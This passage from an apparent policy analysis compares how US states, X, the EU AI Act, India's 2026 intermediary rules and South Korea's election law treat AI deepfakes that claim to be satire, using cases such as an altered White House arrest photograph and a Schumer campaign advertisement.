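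Montana's law also covers media that give a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" from the unaltered original. That test can be applied to a doctored recording, but the public had no recording of this interview. The closest substitute is the article, in which Schumer comes across as explaining his tactics, while in the advertisement he seems to gloat.

California's phrase "an authentic record" gives the clearest answer, because no camera filmed the scene and anyone who takes the video for footage is mistaken, however accurate the quotation. Even if Judge Mendez had not already struck down AB 2839, the law would not have covered the video, because Schumer was not a candidate and the video did not question an election result. A drawback of the phrase is that it could also apply to a documentary that used a cloned voice to read a politician's letters, if viewers mistook the reading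 for an old recording.

The best argument for the committee is that campaigns have always dramatised their opponents' words. Farid answered that the committee could have put the quotation over a picture of Schumer, as campaigns often do. The voice, expression and repetition that the deepfake adds to such a picture are all invented. If those additions persuade anyone, they do so by seeming to show how Schumer felt, and on that point the video misleads viewers who miss the mark in the corner.

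YouTube's label avoids the dispute because it is accurate whether or not the quotation is. But it may still mislead viewers. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that AI labels can make people doubt true claims too, so a viewer who notices the label on this advertisement may conclude that Schumer never said the sentence. A notice reading "Real quotation, AI-generated footage" would be more useful.

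### The arrest photograph

On 22 January 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that had disrupted a church service in St Paul, Minnesota. A local official of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is a pastor at the church. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest at 10:21 a.m. Eastern time, according to The Republic, an Indiana newspaper. Levy Armstrong had a neutral expression in the photograph.

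About half an hour later, the White House's official X account posted a version of the same photograph in which she was sobbing. PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (2026) notes that her skin also looked darker. The caption called her a "far-left agitator" arrested for "orchestrating church riots". Vice President JD Vance reposted the picture. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* describes it as highly realistic, with no watermark or other sign of alteration.

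Noem's post exposed the alteration, because anyone could compare the two pictures. Levy Armstrong's husband had also filmed the arrest. Brook and Raza (2026), in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, report that she does not appear to cry at any point in his video of more than seven minutes. An agent who was filming her can be heard promising that his footage would not go on Twitter and saying, "We don't want to create a false narrative."

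Detection software gave less consistent results. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) describes checks with SynthID, a Google system that looks for hidden marks left by the company's own AI tools. The first check indicated that Google's AI had altered the picture, but a later one indicated it was authentic, and Google could not explain the discrepancy. According to EFF, a digital rights group, The New York Times used a different detector, which found signs of manipulation only in the White House's version. Without Noem's original, the White House's defenders could have cited the favourable SynthID result.

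CBS News reports in *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* that when it asked whether the picture was altered, the press office replied with a link to a post by Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director. Dorr had written that "enforcement of the law will continue" and "the memes will continue," but he did not deny the alteration or explain the joke.

One of Levy Armstrong's lawyers, Jordan Kushner, told CBS News that the picture was prejudicing potential jurors. Two defence lawyers whom The Intercept consulted were more cautious. Jeffrey Lichtman thought some people might interpret her apparent fear as guilt, while Ron Kuby doubted a judge would impose any meaningful sanction. State election laws did not help her because they protect candidates and elections.

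### Why "it was a meme" proves little

Dorr posted his reply on the afternoon of the arrest, after people had begun to question the picture. By then, someone who had meant to deceive the public would have had the same reason to call the picture a meme as someone who had meant it as a joke. The claim was easy to make and impossible to check, so it barely helps to tell the two apart. David Rand, an information scientist at Cornell University, says in *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Huamani, 2026) that the word was presumably meant to shield officials from criticism for posting manipulated media.

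Evidence from before the criticism is stronger, and some of it favours the White House. The account had often posted cartoonish AI pictures, so regular followers might have expected another. Noem had also made the original photograph public, which would have made a deception easy to expose. But Rand found the purpose of the arrest photograph "much more ambiguous" than that of the cartoons. The post announced a real arrest on an account that people also use for government news, and many who saw it would never have seen the original.

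It is also hard to find a joke in the arrest photograph that depends on recognising the fabrication. Viewers have to know that Schumer did not really appear beside a man in a cartoon sombrero to find that video funny, whereas the arrest photograph humiliates Levy Armstrong more effectively if they believe that she cried. That does not prove an intent to deceive, but it is a reason to demand better evidence of satire than a remark made afterwards.

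### X's rule on misleading media

X's earlier *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) generally allowed "memes or satire" if they did not cause "significant confusion about the authenticity of the media". Calling the arrest photograph a meme would not have been enough to exempt it, because the exemption depended on how people understood the image.

The current rule, dated April 2025, does not mention memes or satire in its section on media. It applies only to media that somebody has "shared as authentic", whose meaning a deceptive alteration has fundamentally changed, and that risks widespread confusion or serious harm. The only exception is for non-deceptive sharing. In its *California Terms of Service Report*, X told the state that it had merged its older policies into the new one "without removing or changing any current policy language", but the wording of the two texts differs.

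X could defend leaving the Schumer advertisement alone under its current wording. X lists fabricated media of a real person as an example of manipulation, but the committee had marked the footage as AI-generated, and the quotation was accurate. The arrest photograph is much closer to the prohibited category. Nothing in the post suggested that the image wasn't a real photograph, and the alteration made a composed woman look distraught. The remaining question is whether the confusion was widespread enough or the harm to her serious enough, and X defines neither threshold.

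X has rules for parody accounts that it doesn't apply to single pictures. An account that imitates somebody must carry a parody, commentary or fan label, use a different profile picture, and put a word such as "parody" or "fake" at the start of its name and in its description.

### Three tests of satire

Regulators and platforms can judge whether a work is satire by its maker's intent, signs within the work or the audience's reaction. These tests give different results for the two disputed posts and for Trump's sombrero video.

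| | Sombrero video | Schumer advertisement | Arrest photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's intent | Apparently mockery | To attack Schumer; the committee defended it as accurate, not as a joke | Unclear; officials called it a meme once challenged |
| Signs in the work | Cartoonish costume, mariachi music | Exaggerated grin, small "AI GENERATED" mark | None |
| Audience's reaction | Easy to recognise as fake, in NPR's view | Disputed | Many commenters suspected a fake; others may have believed it |

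Judging content by its creator's intent is fairest to a comedian whose joke misfires, since she wasn't trying to fool anyone. But this test works worst for moderators, who usually have only her word about what she intended. It also doesn't protect the person in the picture, because a failed joke does them the same damage as a lie.

Signs in the work are available to everyone from the moment of publication, and nobody can add them later. But relying on them favours broad humour over deadpan, and absurdity is not always a reliable sign. In March 2023 thousands of people believed an AI-generated picture of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket. A forger could also add a token sign, such as a tiny mark in a corner, and claim the protection given to labelled work. California tried to prevent this by prescribing the size of the notice, a requirement that Mendez found unconstitutional.

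The audience's reaction is closest to what a rule on deception is meant to address, but different audiences react differently. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally praised the White House's social media work, told Huamani that people who are "terminally online" would instantly recognise the arrest photograph as a meme. Their grandparents might not, he said, "because it looks real". Replies don't reliably show how many people fall into each group. CBS News found many comments saying that the picture looked manipulated, but people who believed it had no reason to write that it looked genuine.

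Surveys can be better evidence than replies of whether people were fooled, and they suggest that some people are fooled despite clear labels. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels only slightly reduced belief in false claims that came with AI images. The survey tested false claims in general, and labels might work better or worse on satire. Still, the result makes it unreasonable to require that a joke fool nobody, because some viewers will misjudge almost anything.

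A workable rule would probably depend on whether the work, as first posted, gives its foreseeable audience a fair chance to notice what was made up. The sombrero video easily meets this standard, but the arrest photograph does not. The maker's intent could still affect the penalty. For example, a platform might label a clumsy satirist's post but close a deliberate forger's account.

### Leaving the judgement to users

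X users made the only correction that PetaPixel reported. They attached a Community Note to the White House's post, stating that the picture was "digitally altered" and that the White House had added no disclaimer. They could do this without deciding whether the post was a joke, which is an advantage of correcting a picture over removing it.

This case was unusually easy because the original was already public. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, examined false claims about the November 2026 midterm elections and found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Researchers quoted in the article said that the system works best on clear topics and that partisan bias can affect it. Both are problems for political satire, where users may agree that a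 picture is fake but disagree about whether viewers need to be told.

X has since looked for faster methods. PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026) reports that six days after the arrest, Musk promoted an "edited visuals warning", with few details of how it would work. In March X announced penalties for creators in its payment programme who post AI-made war videos without disclosing it (404 Media, 2026). By November it was testing automated labels that would explain why its software had flagged a post and how the maker had used AI, according to Hutchinson's *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (2026). With a label such as "AI changed this person's expression", viewers would have known what was wrong with the arrest photograph, and X would not have had to decide whether the White House was joking.

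## "Evidently" satirical or artistic: the European Union's deepfake labelling duty

The European Union's AI Act requires people who use AI professionally to disclose their deepfakes, even satirical ones. This duty, in Article 50(4), has applied since 2 August 2026 and does not cover uses the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. The disclosure can be less conspicuous if the work is "evidently" satirical or artistic, so its maker still has to judge whether the audience will recognise it as satire or art.

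### Who has to label a deepfake

The duty applies to deployers, the organisations and professionals who decide to use an AI system. When a journalist makes a deepfake on a newspaper's instructions, the newspaper is the deployer. A company that leaves the use of AI entirely to its advertising agency is not a deployer, and neither is a platform that only hosts the deepfake.

The European Commission's July 2026 guidelines also cover deployers outside the EU who foresee an audience there, for instance because they post on the open internet. On that reading, Christopher Kohls, the American satirist behind the Kamala Harris parody, would have to label any new deepfake he published as part of his business. The Harris video would need no label, because the duty does not apply to deepfakes that predate 2 August 2026.

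Under a May draft by the European Commission (2026), a private individual who made a deepfake of the local mayor to criticise town policy and shared it publicly would have had to label it, because a deepfake that might affect public debate was not "purely personal". The final guidelines dropped this argument and exempted individuals who spread deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity.

The final version exempts many people who have probably never heard of the labelling duty. But whether the duty applies depends on whether the maker is a professional, which is a poor guide to how much harm a deepfake can do. A satirist who earns a regular income from her videos must label a fake speech by the mayor, while a neighbour who posts the same video to try to swing a local vote does not have to.

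### What counts as a deepfake

Article 3(60) covers images, audio and video that somebody has generated or manipulated with AI and that resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events". The content must also be such that it "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The Commission divides this into four criteria, and a deepfake has to meet all of them:

- **Resemblance.** The content must be very similar to its subject, but not necessarily identical.
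- **Existence.** The subject must exist, or be something that plausibly could exist or have existed.
- **Type of subject.** "Persons" includes realistic invented people and features such as a voice, "entities" means animals and other living things, and "events" means realistic scenes.
- **False appearance.** The content must be capable of misleading somebody about its authenticity or truthfulness.

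The second criterion stretches the text furthest because it covers invented people. The Commission justifies this on the ground that the Act is meant to reduce deception and fraud, for which an invented doctor can be as useful as a real one. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that the legal scholar Łabuz had already argued for reading the definition in light of its purpose. The final guidelines also exclude impossible subjects such as dragons only if they have "no potential to mislead", a condition missing from the draft. A believable video of an unknown sea monster might therefore count as a deepfake. If so, the word "existing" adds very little to the definition, which depends almost entirely on whether the content could mislead somebody.

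Content meets that fourth criterion if it is either inauthentic, meaning it did not come about the way it appears to have, or untruthful, meaning what it represents is wrong. The Schumer advertisement would probably count as a deepfake in the EU because its footage is inauthentic, even though the quotation is accurate.

Under the guidelines, the maker's intention does not matter either, although the Act's wording left room for disagreement. Before the guidelines appeared, *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) took recital 134, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, to mean that a deepfake is "intended to falsely convince the recipient". The guidelines reject that reading, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

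The definition of a deepfake takes account of children and other easily misled viewers if they belong to the foreseeable audience, whereas for the separate rule that chatbots must identify themselves, the Commission uses a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Counting easily misled viewers widens the definition, but the audience's expectations can narrow it, since people who do not expect a scene to be real are not misled by it. The deployer can also limit the audience, for example by publishing only in a company newsletter, and then does not have to consider everyone on the internet.

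The Commission gives examples on both sides, mostly without explanation. The reasons in this table are inferences from its four criteria.

| Example | Deepfake? | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower | No | It is impossible and nobody would believe it |
| A realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff | Yes | The executive did not record the message, even if he agrees with it |
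| Cloned voices of a podcast's regular presenters discussing the news | Yes | Listeners expect to hear the presenters themselves |
| A cloned voice for a character in an audiobook | No, if listeners are not misled about who is narrating | They know that the character is invented |
| A product picture that makes the product look better than it is | Yes | It misleads buyers about what they will get |
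| A science presenter in front of an animation of retreating glaciers | No | Viewers understand that it is an illustration |
| Real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie | No | Film audiences expect artificial backgrounds |

Whether an advertiser must label a product picture can depend on the tool used. An advertiser who uses AI to make a burger look juicier may have to label the photograph, but the AI Act imposes no such duty if glycerine and careful lighting produce the same result. Consumer law may still forbid the picture if it is misleading.

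### The lighter duty for satire and art

If a deepfake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", its deployer must still disclose it, but in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". The Commission defines satire as criticism of society, politics, business or public figures through humour, including irony, mockery and pastiche. It defines creative works much more broadly, as anything that involves creative choices, unless the choices are mainly functional or technical. The word "evidently" is therefore the main limit on which works qualify for the lighter duty.

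According to the Commission, the nature of the work must be evident to the people who see it, and anything potentially ambiguous needs the ordinary label. Deployers should consider whether the work uses a style typical of satire or art, such as exaggeration, whether it appears somewhere that people associate with either, and what the audience expects. Deployers can assess all of this when the work is published, so an ambiguous picture would still need the label even if the deployer later called it a meme, as the White House did with its altered arrest photograph.

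A work can be evidently fictional and still falsely appear authentic. Film viewers, for example, know that the story is invented but may wrongly believe that an actor performed a scene that software generated. This explanation fits satire less well, because anyone who gets the joke knows that the politician never said those words. The Commission nevertheless lists a manipulated image that humorously criticises a politician's policies as a deepfake that qualifies for the lighter duty. Perhaps it assumes that some viewers will miss the joke.

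The Eighth Circuit avoided this problem in Minnesota by treating Kohls's parody label as a reason his video was not a deepfake. The Commission has not said whether a label can have that effect in the EU. Rijsbosch and colleagues found no guidance on the point when they applied the definition to social media posts, so they recorded visible AI notices separately and ignored them when deciding what was a deepfake.

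### Where the label goes

A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published in June 2026, explains how to label both kinds of work. About 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. The Commission accepts compliance with the Code as a way of meeting the legal duty, while deployers who don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate.

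For an ordinary deepfake, signatories put an icon with the capital letters "AI", or an equivalent label, where people will notice it at once, such as the top right-hand corner. The label has to be part of the content or appear overlaid on it. In a video, it appears at the beginning and, where possible, at regular intervals. Signatories may also say whether AI generated the content or only modified it, and the Code encourages them to say what was changed, such as a face.

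Evidently satirical or artistic works need the same kind of icon, but it can go beside the picture, in the accompanying description or in the credits. A gallery can put the notice in a leaflet, and a cinema can put it on the ticket. Online, viewers must be able to see the notice without clicking on anything. The Code is not entirely consistent about timing, because it requires disclosure by the time people first encounter the deepfake but also mentions end credits, which they see only afterwards.

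This is much less intrusive than the notice that Judge Mendez thought would "kill the joke" in California, because an icon beside the video leaves the picture untouched and doesn't make the satirist announce that she is joking. But the icon is lost when somebody downloads the video and posts it elsewhere, much as Kohls's "PARODY" title disappeared from Elon Musk's copy. The Code encourages signatories to work with platforms to keep labels attached, but the lighter duty still allows a label beside the video, where copying is most likely to remove it.

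Neither kind of label makes a deepfake lawful. Deployers must still respect the rights of the people they depict, including rights over their image and voice, even in an obvious work of art.

### A film, an advertisement, a documentary and a deadpan parody

If a film uses AI to make a 70-year-old actor look 30, the result is likely to be a deepfake, because the Commission regards de-ageing as a change to an essential part of the performance. But the Commission also gives such films, when shown in a cinema or on a streaming service, as an example of works subject to the lighter duty, so a line in the opening credits would probably be enough. Most viewers already know roughly how old the actor is, and they learn from the notice mainly that software altered his performance. A notice would be more useful for a digital copy of a dead actor, because some viewers might believe the actor had really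 played the part.

Advertisements are harder to classify. The ordinary label applies to a teleshopping video in which synthetic customers demonstrate a product, and to a synthetic influencer who only demonstrates a sponsored product. A comic advertisement in which a de-aged film star fights pirates for a chocolate bar might qualify for the lighter duty. The May draft would have made this harder, because it excluded content with a "primarily" informative or commercial purpose. The final guidelines exclude content only if it is "exclusively" informative or commercial, so an advertisement that also tells a story is more likely to qualify.

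Documentary makers did not get the same concession. If a deepfake is both creative and informative, the Commission says the informative side "should always prevail" and the ordinary label applies. Suppose a documentary recreates a 1962 cabinet meeting in the style of an old newsreel. Even if every line comes from the minutes, the footage is inauthentic, and a note in the credits would not be enough. The guidelines say a documentary may occasionally count as evidently creative, but apart from spoofs, it is hard to think of one that isn't also informative. Still, the stricter rule makes sense for the newsreel, because people may treat a documentary as evidence of what happened.

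Giving priority to information could cause more trouble for political satire. In its guidance on AI-written text, the Commission says informing the public includes communicating opinions. If that also applied to deepfakes, almost every satirical attack on a politician would be partly informative and need the ordinary label. The Commission's example of satire suggests it does not intend this, but the guidelines do not specify how much real information a joke can contain. The Schumer advertisement, which included a genuine quotation, would probably contain too much.

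Deadpan parody is the hardest case. Dawn O'Brien, who challenged Hawaii's law, wanted to publish an AI image of Donald Trump endorsing the state's Democratic governor. She would not have to label it if she published it in the EU as a private individual, but the Babylon Bee would be a deployer if it published the same image. On the Bee's own website, the surrounding jokes might make the satire evident. In a social media feed, a Dutch reader who had never heard of the Bee or the governor could easily mistake the endorsement for real news, because nothing in the image is exaggerated. The Bee would probably need the ordinary label there.

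A crude parody with a cartoonish voice would have a better claim to the lighter label, or might not count as a deepfake at all. The more skilfully a satirist imitates her target, the less evident the satire becomes and the more prominent the label has to be. This follows from the aim of preventing deception, since a skilful imitation fools more people. But it puts the heaviest burden on satire that depends on viewers taking a moment to realise something is wrong.

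The broad viewer test could make this worse. A realistic parody on a public page may count as a deepfake because children could believe it. If the satire must also be evident to those children, hardly any political satire would qualify for the lighter duty. The guidelines do not specify whether a work must be evidently satirical to every group in its audience or only to most viewers.

Failing the test has modest consequences, which counts in the Commission's favour. The Bee could still publish its picture with an icon on it instead of beside it, whereas California's law let any viewer sue over a missing notice. But in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, AI labels only slightly reduced belief in false claims, so a satirist who gives up some of the surprise may not protect many viewers.

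### The platforms' separate duty

Platforms may label deepfakes that the AI Act does not require anyone to label. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections. Article 35(1)(k) lists "prominent markings" as one possible measure and describes the content to be marked in almost the same words as the AI Act's definition of a deepfake. But it covers content made with any editing tool, so it could apply to a skilful Photoshop forgery as well as an AI image, even if a private individual made it.

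Labelling is an option under this law rather than a direct obligation, but the Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend it. They also recommend that a label stay on a post when other users share it on the same platform. Following that recommendation could have kept a label on Musk's copy of the Harris video if he had used X's ordinary repost function, but not if he had uploaded the file again.

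Article 35(1)(k) contains no lighter rule for satire, so a platform that followed its wording could put a prominent label on a parody whose maker was entitled to use a discreet one. Platforms do have some discretion, because their measures only have to be reasonable, proportionate and effective.

Platforms miss a lot of AI content that is much easier to classify than satire. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, made with ten AI tools, to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads within a day. Instagram did best, labelling 14 of 17, while X labelled 7 of 17. When the researchers downloaded the files again, most of the original provenance signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools could detect. Losing these signals makes it harder for the next platform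 to recognise the content.

Applying the legal definition by hand gave the researchers more encouraging results. They had to write additional rules because the guidelines often gave no clear answer for the variety of posts they found. With those rules, pairs of researchers agreed on between 79% and 98% of their main judgements before discussing their disagreements. The researchers had experience with AI content, and their judgements included whether a post was synthetic at all, so the figures do not measure how consistently satirists or moderators would recognise evident satire.

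### Critics, defenders and enforcement

In *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, Garina (2026) criticised the lack of detailed guidance on labelling satire and art. She expected uncertainty to continue because the scope of these categories and the right form of disclosure depended on individual cases. The final guidelines, published after she wrote, added examples but kept the case-by-case approach. The Code suggests where to place a label, but it leaves open the earlier and harder question of which works are evidently satirical or artistic enough to use those placements.

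Sekwenz is more concerned about what happens after a mistake. She argues that people need to know why a platform labelled their work and be able to challenge the decision, because a false label can damage a reputation or lead the platform to reduce a post's reach. The AI Act's lighter duty does not address this because it governs the satirist's own label, not one that a platform adds.

Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, defends labelling on broader grounds than preventing deception. eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* quotes her as saying that Europeans have "a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read. This helps to explain why the Act does not exempt satire. A label on a joke that everyone understands prevents no deception, but it still tells people that AI was involved. Her argument fits the Act's definition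 of a deepfake less well, because AI content that could not mislead anyone falls outside it and needs no visible label.

National authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them, so a politician could report a satirist who mocked him, as candidates did in Montana. For small and medium-sized businesses, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower, so a satirical magazine with a turnover of €500,000 would face at most €15,000. Authorities also consider whether a violation was deliberate or negligent, so the maker's state of mind matters when they set the penalty.

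Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) reported experts' warnings that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement. No fine or formal case under Article 50(4) appears to have become public by early December 2026. Until an authority or court decides a case, a cautious satirist has good reason to use the ordinary label even on an obvious joke, because Article 50 sets no penalty for labelling too prominently.

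## Removal on short deadlines: India's 2026 rules and South Korea's election ban

Since 20 February 2026, platforms in India have had three hours, down from 36, to take down unlawful content, synthetic or not, after a court order or an official notice. A satirist there who misjudges her audience can therefore lose her video within hours, whereas in the European Union the same mistake is a misplaced label, and any fine comes later.

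### From the draft to the final rules

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) proposed rules on "synthetically generated information" in October 2025. The draft, *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), covered anything created or altered with a computer so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". Read literally, this definition includes almost every edited photograph, because a holiday picture with brighter colours still looks authentic. The draft also did not limit the term to pictures and sound, so an AI-written letter could have counted.

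The Gazette of India (2026) published the final version on 10 February, with a narrower definition and much shorter deadlines.

| | October 2025 draft | February 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Any information | Images, audio and video |
| Realism | Reasonably appears authentic or true | Appears real, and shows a person or event in a way likely to seem indistinguishable from a real one |
| Editing | No exclusions | Excludes routine or good-faith editing that does not materially change the meaning |
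| Label | At least 10% of the picture's area, or the first 10% of a recording | Prominent, with no fixed size |
| Removal after a court order or official notice | 36 hours, unchanged | 3 hours |
| Action on complaints about intimate images or impersonation | 24 hours, unchanged | 2 hours |

Like the EU's exception for standard editing, India's exclusion for editing depends on whether the meaning changes. It covers changes such as colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression. Separate exclusions cover translation, accessibility work and illustrative content in documents or training materials. In *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, Nanda (2026) welcomed the exclusions and the end of the 10% label, which he thought had no real connection to the rules' purpose.

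The October draft did not include the shorter deadlines, so people who commented on it had no particular reason to ask how its definition would work if platforms had only three hours to apply it.

### Where satire falls

Neither version exempts satire. The final rules prohibit a realistic parody if it misrepresents what somebody said or did "in a manner that is likely to deceive", and online services must use technical measures to stop people making or sharing it. A realistic parody that is not likely to deceive needs a prominent label and, where feasible, permanent metadata. India has no equivalent of the EU's lighter label for evident satire. *IT Act & Rules*, an FAQ from MeitY, lists an AI-generated image of a person at an event that never happened as an example of synthetic information, and much political satire fits that description.

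Whether a parody is prohibited or only needs a label therefore depends on the words "likely to deceive", and the rules do not specify whom. The comedy page's video of a mayor banning dogs would probably need only a label if the platform took its caption into account. A platform that worried about people who skip captions could treat the same video as prohibited. Nanda objects that a realistic depiction is not necessarily deceptive, and that the rules do not require any harm beyond the likelihood of deception.

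The rules also allow a platform, "in accordance with applicable law", to reveal the identity of a prohibited item's creator to the victim. Nanda points out that no judge or official has to approve the disclosure. A politician who convinced a platform that a parody was deceptive might learn the name of the anonymous satirist who made it.

### How a deadline magnifies a vague definition

With enough staff, a platform could apply a clear definition about as accurately in three hours as in 36. Extra time helps most when the decision depends on facts outside the file, such as whether the account's followers know it as a comedy page or whether the politician really said the line. A shorter deadline makes the platform decide on more posts while it is still unsure.

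When a platform is unsure whether to remove a post, its decision depends on the consequences of wrongly removing it or wrongly leaving it up. Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, but a platform can lose that protection by leaving unlawful content up after a valid notice. Under the 2026 rules, removing content in compliance with them does not put that protection at risk.

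Suppose that wrongly keeping a post harms a platform 20 times as much as wrongly removing one. The platform then does better to remove any post with more than a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of being unlawful. Moderators with two days to review doubtful posts might become almost certain whether most of them are lawful. If they had only three hours, they might still give many a 20% or 30% chance of being unlawful, and the platform would remove all of those. These numbers are invented, but any large difference between the two harms has the same effect. Nanda adds that such deadlines push platforms towards automated moderation, which handles satire poorly and often lacks the linguistic and cultural knowledge needed to moderate posts in India's many languages.

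This argument applies less directly to the three-hour rule than to the others, because under that rule a judge or official has already decided that the content is unlawful. Officials who send notices need written authorisation, and police officers must hold at least the rank of Deputy Inspector General. But a platform still must check that an order is genuine. In November 2026, X told an Indian court that police orders to block the accounts of two prominent free-speech groups were fake, according to Daily Maverick's *X says police order demanding removal of Indian free-speech groups’ accounts* (2026).

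The two-hour rule is more dangerous for satire because it covers complaints about impersonation, including morphed images. The platform itself must decide whether a video impersonates a politician or parodies him. The duty to keep prohibited content off a service leaves even less time, because software has to make that decision before anyone sees the post.

### Satirists blocked under other powers

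In the best-documented case since the new rules took effect, the government used Section 69A of the Information Technology Act instead. On 18 March 2026 the IT ministry, MeitY, ordered X to block Dr Nimo Yadav, Prateek Sharma's satirical account mocking Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and 11 other accounts (Jha, *Dr Nimo Yadav account blocked on orders of MEITY*). *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes Section 69A as a power to order blocking on specified grounds. Notices under Section 79 target unlawful content.

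The government accused the account of "spreading false narratives involving the Prime Minister" and "portraying him in bad taste". According to ThePrint, the order also cited AI-manipulated content. Scroll's *Delhi HC restores satirical X accounts ‘Dr Nimo Yadav’, ‘Nehr who’* reports the government's argument that false information of this kind could affect public order and threaten internal security. But the government's objection went beyond realistic fakes, since portraying someone in bad taste is different from deceiving people. OPB's *India cracks down on satirists* (2026) quotes a line Sharma had written, "Elect a clown, expect a circus", which no definition of synthetic media could cover.

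X told the ministry that blocking whole accounts was disproportionate and that the order did not comply with Section 69A. In early April the Delhi High Court restored Sharma's account but kept the posts named in the order under a "temporary" block. The court also directed him to appear before a committee that would review the posts, according to Moneylife's *Delhi High Court Orders Dr Nimo Yadav X Account To Be Restored*.

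Courts can also order removal directly. In November 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of AI-generated videos, images and posts that allegedly defamed and demeaned Rekha Gupta, Delhi's chief minister. Webindia123's *Delhi HC orders removal of AI-generated videos targeting Rekha Gupta* (2026) reports that the court's reason was that satire must not inflict an "irreparable wound" on a person's dignity. That reasoning would apply even if every viewer knew the videos were fake, so a parody label might not have prevented their removal.

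In another case, the film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy posted a satirical comment on X about a regional party's position on a bill to redraw constituencies. Within hours, X told him that it had restricted the post at MeitY's request, Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why*. Nothing suggests that AI was involved.

Rangaswamy knew who had asked for the removal, but Sharma first learned of his order from X, which gave him no reasons. Section 69A orders are confidential by default. In October 2026 the Punjab and Haryana High Court held that users must also receive such orders, according to Hindustan Times' *HC: Social media user must get govt order of content blocking* (2026). MeitY has since advised platforms to share takedown notices with the people affected. But Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) notes that the advice does not cover Section 69A orders,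 so it would not have helped Sharma.

### South Korea's 90-day ban

South Korea bans a whole class of campaign material, which avoids the question of whether a particular fake deceives voters. Article 82-8 of its Public Official Election Act, in force since January 2024, forbids anyone to make or share AI-generated images, audio or video that are hard to distinguish from reality for election campaigning in the 90 days before a vote. A crude cartoon falls outside the ban. The ban applies even if the material is labelled, though the law permits labelled material earlier in a campaign.

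The article has no exemption for satire. A satirist's main protection is that the ban covers only material made for campaigning, but South Korean law counts trying to defeat a candidate as campaigning. A satirist who wants the politician she mocks to lose could therefore fall under the ban, as she could under Minnesota's law, which requires intent to influence the result.

South Korea's election regulator, the National Election Commission, asked for 388 deepfake videos to come down in the 2024 general election and 10,510 in the presidential election a year later, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations* reports that the number for the local elections of 3 June 2026 had passed 10,300 by 28 May, six days before the vote, so the final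 total was presumably higher.

Very few cases went beyond a deletion request. On the eve of the 2024 vote, the commission had made 384 deletion requests under Article 82-8, issued one warning and twice asked somebody to comply with the law, according to Asia Business Daily's *Illegal Election Campaigns Rampant Online*. Daum's *Deepfakes, real votes* reported 8,832 deletion requests, 32 warnings, two criminal complaints and one request for an investigation at one point in the 2026 campaign. That is about one warning or referral for every 250 deletion requests, and only the two complaints and the investigation request could have led directly to a prosecution. The ratio is rough, because one person who received a warning may have made many of the posts.

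On 9 February 2026, the commission made its first police complaint since the deepfake provisions took effect. It reported a candidate named Park for false information, over material with a face and voice fabricated using AI, and he withdrew two weeks later. The complaint cannot have been based on the 90-day ban, which did not start until March.

### What would prove over-removal

The gap between more than 10,000 deletion requests and a handful of complaints doesn't prove that the commission removes harmless material. The complaints and warnings were for intentional or malicious cases, and a supporter can break the ban without malice by sharing a realistic clip. The share of mistaken requests can't be determined from the total of 10,300. An error rate of 2% would affect about 200 posts, while 40% would affect about 4,100.

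Deletion requests do not always lead to removal. Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight* reports commission data on 251,379 illegal posts of all kinds from four elections between 2022 and 2025, of which 11,105 were still online despite deletion requests. The jump in recorded deepfakes from 388 to 10,510 might reflect more deepfakes, a more active search for them, or both.

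India's totals are even harder to interpret. Meta restricted 5.44 million items there in the first half of 2026, up from 28,000 a year earlier, according to Surya and Usmani. The figure covers all kinds of content, and the government says most takedowns over the past two years have targeted financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. The Software Freedom Law Centre (SFLC.in), a digital rights group, found that most of the content taken down after youth protests in May was political. Its *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026) describes a crackdown on posts during later protests against the chief election commissioner. The May finding challenges the government's account for that period, but political content can also be unlawful, and much of it may not have been synthetic.

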